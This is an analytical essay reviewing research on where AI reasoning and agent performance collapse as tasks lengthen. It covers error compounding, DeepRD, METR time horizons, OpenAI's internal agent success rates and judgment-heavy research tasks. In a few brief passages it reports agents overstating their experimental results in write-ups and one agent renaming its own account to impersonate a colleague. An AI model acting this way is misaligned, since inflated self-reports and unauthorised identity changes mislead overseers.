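One objection is that the answers may be too long for models to write out in full. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. In one replication, a model also wrote that it would stop early to keep the answer from getting too long, which a scorer that requires every move counts as a failure. But Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, and even the full nine-disk solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Abbreviated answers also can't explain wrong moves, and Claude's first error on ten disks often came at around move 100.

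A more damaging objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three people, so a zero on those puzzles doesn't measure the model's reasoning. The impossible puzzles exaggerate the collapse but didn't cause it. *The Illusion of Thinking* points out that Claude already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves, yet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi.

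Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They usually succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models evidently had the method, but they may not have worked it out themselves, since it appears in many programming textbooks. Writing a program for a procedure is also different from carrying the procedure out. The program is good enough for someone deciding what to give an agent with a computer, but it doesn't show whether the model's own reasoning has a limit. On that question, it matters more that supplying the method didn't help, which suggests that the models were failing at execution.

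### How small errors make a cliff

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability *e*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 0.69 / *e*

because ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e* when *e* is small. A model that errs on 1% of steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.1% has a horizon of 693. Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

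| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error per move | 0.01% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

A model with a constant 0.1% chance of error on each move would solve most eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take at least 255 moves, but almost no twelve-disk ones, which take at least 4,095. On a chart, its success rate would drop sharply as the number of disks increased. Such a drop can therefore occur without any change in reasoning.

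By the same arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy per step can make the horizon much longer. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that doing this through training compute alone takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

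Compounding error does not explain everything Apple found. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same place in both. In River Crossing, Claude produced valid moves only up to about the fourth. For half of its attempts to fail by then, it would have to get about 16% of moves wrong, compared with 0.7% for half of its ten-disk Hanoi attempts to fail by move 100. That looks more like an inability to plan the crossing than a slip in execution. Apple's researchers suggest that the models had seen few solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web.

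### When the model only has to follow a plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the models were given both the plan (the sequence of words) and all the necessary knowledge (the dictionary), they only had to carry out the plan.

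All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, the chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best model in the main comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the models were getting less accurate as they went along.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no mistakes, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, though larger models largely avoided this loss. Adding wrong totals to the record lowered accuracy further, and the more there were, the worse the models did. Larger models were just as susceptible to these planted errors. A language model learns to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so wrong totals in the record make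 another wrong total more likely. People, by contrast, usually get better at a task with practice.

Writing a chain of thought removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, which were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers rather than plausible continuations, or because the software deleted their earlier chains of thought. But the models Apple tested were also reasoning models, and they collapsed within a single answer, so their collapse must have had another cause.

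Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose one. To produce each token, a language model uses a mechanism called attention, which weighs up the earlier tokens and should pick out the few that matter. Their hypothesis is that attention also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. In a long, repetitive task the resulting errors push in similar directions and add up, and once the total passes a threshold the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which errors can go. When there are two directions, it simplifies to

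*a* = 1 − exp(−1 / (*rc*²))

Because of the *c*², accuracy stays near 100% for longer than it would with compounding error, then falls faster. If two models both have a 50% chance of success at 100 moves, the one with a constant error rate has an 80% chance at 32 moves and 25% at 200, while the one that follows this formula has an 80% chance at 66 moves and 16% at 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the disks random labels so that models could not recite a memorized solution, and supplied a simple rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The formula fitted this decline well, while a constant error rate fitted it poorly. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli think the model used different methods for numbers of different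 lengths, and the formula fitted when they made it use one method. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of decline, so these results are better evidence that errors build up gradually than that attention is the cause.

One prediction of the attention account did hold up. If models lose track of which digit is which, labeling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which attaches a power of *x* to every digit. Flash then beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt. If a fixed limit on reasoning caused the errors, labeling the digits should not have helped.

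### Searching among branches

Every move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple rule, so the puzzle is a poor test of search. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test to replace it, the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD). The model is given a long list of one-way connections between numbered points and must find a path from one point to another. In a second version, the connections are written as sentences such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", with invented words in place of the real ones, and the model must choose the next step of a proof.

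DeepRD measures difficulty by lookahead. A traveler at a fork may have to explore both roads for some distance before learning which one leads to the destination. If each round of exploration goes one step further along every branch, lookahead is the number of rounds needed to determine the first move. A road without forks has a lookahead of one, however long it is.

On an older test of the same skill, o3-mini found the path in 99% of the hard cases, which made the problem look solved. But Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated that those cases had an average lookahead below about 1.8, whereas DeepRD's range from 2 to 800. In the version with numbered points, reasoning models' accuracy dropped steeply at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and earlier when there were more branches. In the proof version, it dropped at around 16 to 32, after which the models did no better than guessing. On a small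 sample with lookaheads of 300 and 512, OpenAI's full o3 model found 10% of paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

The output limits Lawsen pointed to do not explain these results, because the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem instead of doubling with each step, and the reasoning models rarely reached their token limit. The models tended to write less as lookahead increased, so the shrinking effort Apple found was not limited to its puzzles.

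The kinds of mistakes models made give less support to the idea of a ceiling. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a connection in the prompt, then reasoned sensibly from that mistake. Models also failed on long chains of connections with no branches, which required no search, but were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the connections in the order of travel. Much of the difficulty evidently came from having to find the right line in a long, shuffled list many times, since small errors compound over repeated lookups.

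Rameshkumar and colleagues also tried to relate these limits to ordinary problems. In a large knowledge graph drawn from Wikidata, 99% of searches had a lookahead of about 100 or less. Mathematical proofs seemed more likely to exceed the limits. The researchers used the number of lines in a proof as a stand-in for lookahead, and found that about half of the proofs in one collection were longer than 16 lines and a quarter were longer than 32. If the threshold applied to proofs, models should fail at a large share of routine ones. Models have since proved the local smoothing conjecture, so either the number of lines is a bad stand-in or newer models can work far beyond the old threshold.

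### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent case for a ceiling. It keeps the content of three tasks fixed and varies only the number of steps, from 5 to 50. One task applies rotations and shifts to a three-by-three grid. Another updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. The third follows ten agents who form alliances and rivalries. Each new relationship can imply others, and the model has to update them all and then report the relationship between two of the agents.

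On the first two tasks, accuracy fell gradually. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the variables task, solved 98% of five-step problems and 55% of fifty-step ones, roughly what an error rate of 1.3% per step would predict. On the alliances task, Claude solved 35% of problems at five steps and 5% at ten, and the other four models did worse. Chapra and colleagues put Claude's 50% horizon on that task at 4.7 steps, but the fitted curve behind this figure overestimates its accuracy, predicting 48% at five steps and 23% at ten.

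Some of the few successes were probably luck. More than half of Claude's correct answers on the alliances task followed a wrong intermediate step, as did 14.5% of its correct answers across all three tasks. Marking only the final answers would not have revealed these errors.

Chapra and colleagues suggest that the alliances task exposes a limit in the design of language models, because one wrong relationship spreads to every other that depends on it and attention has no built-in way to keep such nested relationships apart. As evidence, they report that Claude failed all 20 problems with 15 steps, whether or not they told it to write out the full state after every update. But marking each agent's position in the text raised its score to 20%, so the limit was not absolute.

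The larger weakness is the choice of models. The newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the study included no reasoning models. Chapra and colleagues call this their main limitation and say that good results from such models would undermine their explanation.

### Have newer models moved the point of collapse?

Where researchers have compared models on the same task, later models have generally collapsed at much higher complexity. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single answer while staying at least 80% accurate. Without a chain of thought, no model they tested got beyond about six. With a chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, managed more than 100. Among later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5, from August 2025, 2,176.

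Results vary widely among models released within a few months of one another, so the trend isn't smooth. The test is also lenient, because numbers can be added in any order. A model could total several groups separately, so 2,176 additions need not be 2,176 dependent steps. Still, any fixed ceiling on carrying out simple instructions would have to be far above where people first looked for one.

Organizing the work better can extend the limit even without a better model. *LEAD* (2026) describes solving puzzles one move at a time, with the model seeing only the current position. This keeps earlier mistakes and old reasoning from accumulating in its context, but it also removes history that might reveal a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) introduces MAKER, a system that breaks the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and has repeated model calls vote on each one.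 It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. An even chance of doing so requires an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves.

Voting can lower the error rate that far because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong at random, a majority of three calls is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, which raises the 50% horizon from 69 moves to about 2,300. More votes would raise it further. Voting works only if the model usually gets each step right and doesn't always make the same mistakes. It would do little for River Crossing if the model could not plan the crossing.

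There is less evidence on problems that need search. On DeepRD, reasoning models handled more complex problems than ordinary ones, so the limit has moved somewhat. But the newest model tested was o3, from April 2025, and the frontier time horizon grew about sixfold in the next ten months. A fixed ceiling on search is therefore still possible, but supporting that claim would require evidence that late-2026 models fail at the same lookahead as o3.

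### Why longer work doesn't fit the simple formula

Under the constant-error formula, METR's 50% time horizon should be 0.69/*e* and its 80% horizon 0.22/*e*, a ratio of 3.1 whatever the error rate. METR's figures for GPT-5 give a ratio of about 5.5, so success on METR's tasks falls more slowly with task length than the formula predicts, whereas success on puzzles often falls faster.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a half-life model of AI agents, in which the chance of failing at any moment stays constant during a task, as in radioactive decay. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that this model is probably wrong and that the chance of failing declines during a task. Agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

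Ord's change of mind follows a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, which used a formula with one more adjustable number. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

exp(−(λ*t*)<sup>κ</sup>)

where λ sets the overall failure rate and κ sets how that rate changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, it declines as the task goes on. *The Half-Life Tax* gives Hamilton's estimates as about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. The ratio of the two horizons becomes 3.1<sup>1/κ</sup>, so GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a κ of about two-thirds. Larger models had lower failure rates but no consistent difference in κ.

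The error rate can decline because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, even if agents don't improve as they work. Suppose an agent gets one step in 1,000 wrong on half of its tasks and one in 50 wrong on the other half. Each task has a constant error rate, but across all tasks the agent has an 80% chance of success at 23 steps and a 50% chance at 111, a ratio of 4.8. By step 111, it has failed most of the hard tasks, so nearly all the remaining runs are on easy ones. At 500 steps it still has a 30% chance of success, compared with 4% for an agent with a single constant error rate and the same 50% horizon.

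GPT-5 solved some tasks near its horizon every time and others never, which fits this explanation. This evidence is more reliable than the ratio, which depends partly on METR's choice of curve. Some other curves doubled the 80% horizon for recent models, and doubling GPT-5's would reduce its ratio to 2.7.

The simple formula also doesn't apply when an agent can correct its mistakes, because it assumes that any mistake makes the whole attempt fail. If an agent corrects nine mistakes out of ten, an error rate of 0.1% per step is effectively 0.01%. That would raise its chance of solving ten-disk Hanoi from 36% to 90%.

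Reasoning models seem to be better at recovering from detected failures, but the advantage depends on the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, on tests that reward step-by-step computation, they recovered two to three times as often as models without reasoning training. On LogiQA2, a logic test, the models without that training recovered slightly more often and scored higher.

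AI agents can fail at long tasks because they don't correct their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had Claude analyze 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of runs, something contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. None of the attempted corrections removed the error.

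These figures show that many failures were avoidable with information the agents already had, so better checking could extend the horizon even if the error rate per step stayed the same. They don't measure how often agents recover from errors, because they cover only failed runs, and a run that recovered would probably have succeeded.

### How much depends on written steps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If it must answer at once, all the work has to fit within that limit, which is why models in Sinha and colleagues' test managed so few additions without a chain of thought. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model start the next step from there. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it also removes small errors in the model's internal numbers, because writing "7" rounds a slightly inexact value to exactly 7.

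*Think Fast* (June 2026), Ward and colleagues' study of models without a chain of thought, measures how much this matters as models improve. Time horizons doubled every 373 days without written steps and every 182 days for agents with full tools. At those rates, the first roughly doubles in a year and the second roughly quadruples, so the ratio between them doubles about once a year.

A growing part of what agents can do therefore depends on writing out their reasoning and using tools. The agents had both, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each one helped. Running a program gives an agent exact results, which is a different kind of help from writing out its reasoning.

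Training can also improve how well models reason without writing out steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) used a modified DeepRD to train models on problems requiring increasing lookahead. The models learned to search further ahead, but only up to a point. A limit on what a model can do in one pass would not limit an agent, which can write down its findings and continue from there.

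## How do models perform on real work and on tasks that need judgement?

Models succeed less often on real work than on benchmark tasks of the same length. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without human intervention 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. On METR's tasks, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier worked example would finish about 90% of three-hour tasks. Weak judgment probably explains part of that gap. Vague requests, missing background and different ways of measuring task length probably explain much of the rest.

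### Code that passed its tests but wasn't ready to use

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the time horizon in March 2025, noted that the best models had horizons of about an hour but could not reliably do even low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's.

In a randomized trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%, so people's impressions are poor evidence of how much AI helps them.

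A month later, METR gave 18 tasks from these projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then read the code as a maintainer would and found none of it ready to add to the project. The agent often got the core functionality right but left out tests or documentation, or wrote code that would be hard to maintain.

Both results are now dated, and METR's 2026 updates are more favorable to AI. In February, METR reported that developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with newer AI tools, and newly recruited developers 4% less, although neither result ruled out no effect. The true savings were probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which it helped most. In March, METR had maintainers review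 AI-written code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. They would have accepted roughly half of it, a big improvement on none in the earlier study, though the tasks and reviewers were different.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has since published much larger studies of its own staff. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in September and covers tasks that researchers gave coding agents in their daily work, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. These tasks are a better sample of real work than METR's, since nobody picked them just because a program could score them. But OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and the classifier may miss the same mistakes that the agents miss.

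The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if the outcome were uncertain in 40 of 100 sessions, and agents succeeded in 46% of the other 60, their true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

According to OpenAI, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Agents still needed a lot of steering on longer work, and over half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the frequent interventions because the claim is about supervised agents, whose success rate is much lower when they work alone.

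On November 18, OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents succeed without intervention. The rates in the first two rows of the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows are rough time horizons, calculated by fitting METR's logistic curve to each month's two rates and assuming that tasks are 2.8 hours long in one band and 5.7 hours long in the other.

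| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slightly slower than the recent doubling time of three to four and a half months on METR's tasks. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed, but that estimate is less reliable because it comes from extending a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either. Still, the pattern would make sense if agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing in some ways that have little to do with length.

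Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for its users. The tasks may also have differed in length, but the low figure for serving code is still surprising because such code is fairly easy to check by running and timing it. Real work can evidently be hard for an agent even when the result is easy to verify. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and an agent that doesn't know the system can write code that works on its own but fails when it is added.

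OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not measure capability alone. The success rate rises without any improvement in the agents when researchers learn what agents are good at and send them more suitable work, but it falls when researchers come to trust agents and send them harder work. The September report describes a shift toward higher-level and longer tasks, so harder work did hold the rate down, though grouping tasks by length removes some of that effect.

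The figures also lack a human baseline. A capable colleague given the same one-paragraph request, with no chance to ask questions, would fail some three-hour tasks too. Without that colleague's success rate, we can't say how far 46% is below human level.

Researchers find the agents useful despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That answer may overstate the benefit, since the trade was hypothetical and the developers in METR's 2025 trial badly overestimated how much AI helped them. But a success rate near 50% can still be very useful when failures waste little time. Someone who spends ten minutes checking each of four attempts at three-hour tasks gains several hours if two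 of them work. On an average day, over two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working at once at the busiest point.

The same interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", meaning plausible output of little value. Very little of what agents wrote in the September data was high-level planning, so the success rates mostly describe work that a person had already decided was worth doing.

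### Is the real horizon 33 times shorter?

Naam's November 2026 essay makes the strongest claim about the gap between benchmarks and real work. It compares 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own work, and concludes that the benchmark estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Naam estimates the benchmark side of the ratio indirectly, by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into the horizon it would be expected to have on METR's scale. Epoch AI uses item-response theory to combine results from many benchmarks into the ECI, a single capability score. The ratios of 33 and 41 use estimates matched to the models in the companies' data. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the overall frontier on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

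Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, so its published success rates support a horizon of about that length. Multiplying the internal horizons by 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google gives matched benchmark horizons of a little over six hours for both companies.

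The choice of benchmark figure therefore changes the ratio about fourfold, and the larger figure, 26.7 hours, looks too high. METR's standard method gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only four or five hours by September. Horizons grow exponentially as ECI scores rise, so a modest error in converting scores into hours produces a large error in the estimate. Naam acknowledges the objection that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Six hours is a more reasonable estimate, but it still leaves a very large gap to explain.

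Some of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure different people's time. METR times skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make the same repairs. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time one of its own researchers would need, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale, cutting the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. This conversion relies on a handful of repairs, and an AI's estimate of human time may not match an insider's pace. But the possible adjustment is large enough that the ratio of 33 can't be treated as purely a difference in ability.

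Impossible tasks could have a similar effect, an objection Naam also takes up. Researchers sometimes ask for things that no agent could deliver alone, for example because the request leaves out a necessary fact, the agent lacks permission to use a system, or the idea being tested is wrong. If 15% of tasks are impossible in this sense, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks, because 0.80 / 0.85 is about 0.94. On METR's curve, this means log-odds of 2.77 rather than 1.39, twice as far from the 50% point. With the slope in the worked example (*b* = 0.6), the agent's 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its length.

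The same 15% would shorten the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent would have an 80% horizon, however capable it was. An 80% horizon on real work therefore depends heavily on the quality of the requests, and it would grow slowly even if agents improved fast.

Naam's other main claim is that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. At an 80% success rate it probably is, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. At a 50% success rate, the rough figures above grew almost as fast as the benchmark. So the claim that real-world progress is far slower than progress on tests depends heavily on which success rate is used.

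Naam's data also leave out Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, because the company has not published comparable figures. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic publishes an index in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises. The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An agent can lead a task and still need help with it, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers",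 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's agents had already closed the gap in September.

Google's other statements agree with its short internal horizon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that the model does not significantly accelerate AI research from end to end, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, notes that the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists Google's two critical levels of AI research ability, one for automation and one for acceleration, as not reached.

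These objections matter little to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. A request that fails because it was vague has still failed, and the 12-minute figure is a fair guide to how much unsupervised work one can count on today. But it is far too low as a measure of what models can do when the request is clear. Naam is right that benchmarks are optimistic because tests scored by a program favor well-defined tasks, and credits METR with recognizing the problem and working on it.

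### Designing tests and judging arguments

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks whose results a program cannot score. Newsroom America describes two of them in its summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers rate the design. A good design has to measure something people care about, resist shortcuts and be practical to run, and it is hard to tell whether a design does so until someone has tried it. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the models have improved. A year ago METR rated their work "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This bar is presumably lower than the standard for an evaluation METR would want to use.

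In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of arguments with human ratings that METR also used to test Opus 5.5 before its release. Unlike most tests of judgment, it requires almost no background, so a poor score is harder to blame on missing context. The score could still reflect a difference in taste, because the correct answers are themselves human opinions, and a person is more likely than a model to think like the raters.

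METR has seen similar weaknesses in agents doing longer research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A model can make such mistakes in deciding what to do even when it carries out every step well.

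METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. By late September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR was not certain, but thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on them. This is a reason for caution, because Anthropic cites external testing to support its conclusion that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers.

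These results are weak evidence of how fast models are improving. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year suggests that the limit of what models can do is moving, but a doubling time can't be calculated from two labels given by one group of raters. Raters' standards may also change as models improve. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended ones and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

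### Agents attempting new research

A more direct test is to have agents attempt research and compare their results with what people achieved. Epoch AI did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

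Unlike designing an evaluation, this task had a clear measure of success, because the models could run an experiment to see whether the new method beat the old one. Their failure is therefore hard to blame on vague goals, and their overstated write-ups suggest that they judged their own evidence poorly.

This is a demanding comparison, however, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and researchers try and drop many methods for each one that works. A good researcher with the same budget and a few weeks might also have achieved only a small part of the gain. The test therefore doesn't show that these models did worse than a typical human attempt, only that they could not reliably match a successful one.

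Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Those researchers were strict judges because they had thought about the questions for a long time and knew what a convincing answer would need. Two questions are also too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the agents' competent engineering and unconvincing research match what METR saw in Mythos 5 and what OpenAI's staff complained about.

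The source of research ideas at OpenAI may already be changing. The researchers it interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. These are a few people's impressions of their own company's product, and "helped generate" could mean anything from a real discovery to a useful conversation. Still, they suggest that current models can contribute at least some ideas.

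### Do models lack judgment, or do real tasks lack context?

These results may mean that models lack judgment. Developers train them mainly on tasks whose results can be checked, so they learn to reach goals someone else has set and get much less practice at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. If so, models would keep improving on METR's older tasks, while people would still choose the research questions and throw out bad results.

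The other possible explanation is that real tasks are badly specified. A researcher who asks an agent to fix the data pipeline knows which faults matter, who else relies on it and what the team tried last month, but the agent has only what it can find in the files. A newcomer would struggle in the same way, as METR's contractors did with its software. If this is the main problem, better records, wider access and letting agents ask questions would help a good deal even if models got no smarter.

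The second reading explains OpenAI's success rates better. Agents did badly on serving code, where results are easy to check but the surrounding system is complicated. The 80% horizon barely changed while the 50% horizon more than doubled, as would happen if a steady share of requests had no chance of success. A large part of Naam's ratio could come from comparing the time insiders take with the time outsiders take.

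It does not explain the other three results. A model that rates arguments worse than people do is given the whole argument. Mythos 5 chose the wrong measures of success on a task that included choosing them, and Epoch's models had a clear target but overstated how close they had come to it. Lack of judgment is the more natural explanation for all three results, although each comes from a single task or a few models.

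The two problems also overlap, because noticing that a request is ambiguous takes judgment. An experienced employee who gets a vague request asks one good question before starting. An agent that guesses and works for an hour in the wrong direction lacked context, but it also failed to notice that the context was missing.

OpenAI could use its existing records to help determine whether the tasks or the agent were at fault. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in its September data involved a human intervention. The tasks were at fault if most of those messages supplied a fact the agent had no way of finding, and the agent was at fault if most of them told it to stop pursuing a bad idea.

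## Has progress sped up, and what could slow it?

Progress on tests with checkable answers has very probably sped up since 2024. It may have sped up again since late 2025, but most of the evidence for that comes from one company, which kept much of it secret. METR's doubling times also got shorter over these years, though how much shorter depends on the tasks and period chosen. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a second measure of the pace.

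### One scale from many tests

The ECI puts models on a single scale even when they have taken different tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, gives the formula as

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 2 becomes 88%.

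Epoch AI works from the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, without the human completion times that METR has. It looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce those scores.

Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test and model Y scores 88%. With a slope of 1, Y is two units more capable than X. On a harder test that X never took, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%, which is another two units if the slope is again 1. That puts Z four units above X, so the formula predicts Z would score 98% on the easy test. But if the harder test has a slope of 2, the same scores put Z only one unit above Y. To work out the slope, Epoch needs models that took both tests, but most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks.

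The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7.

### The break in 2024

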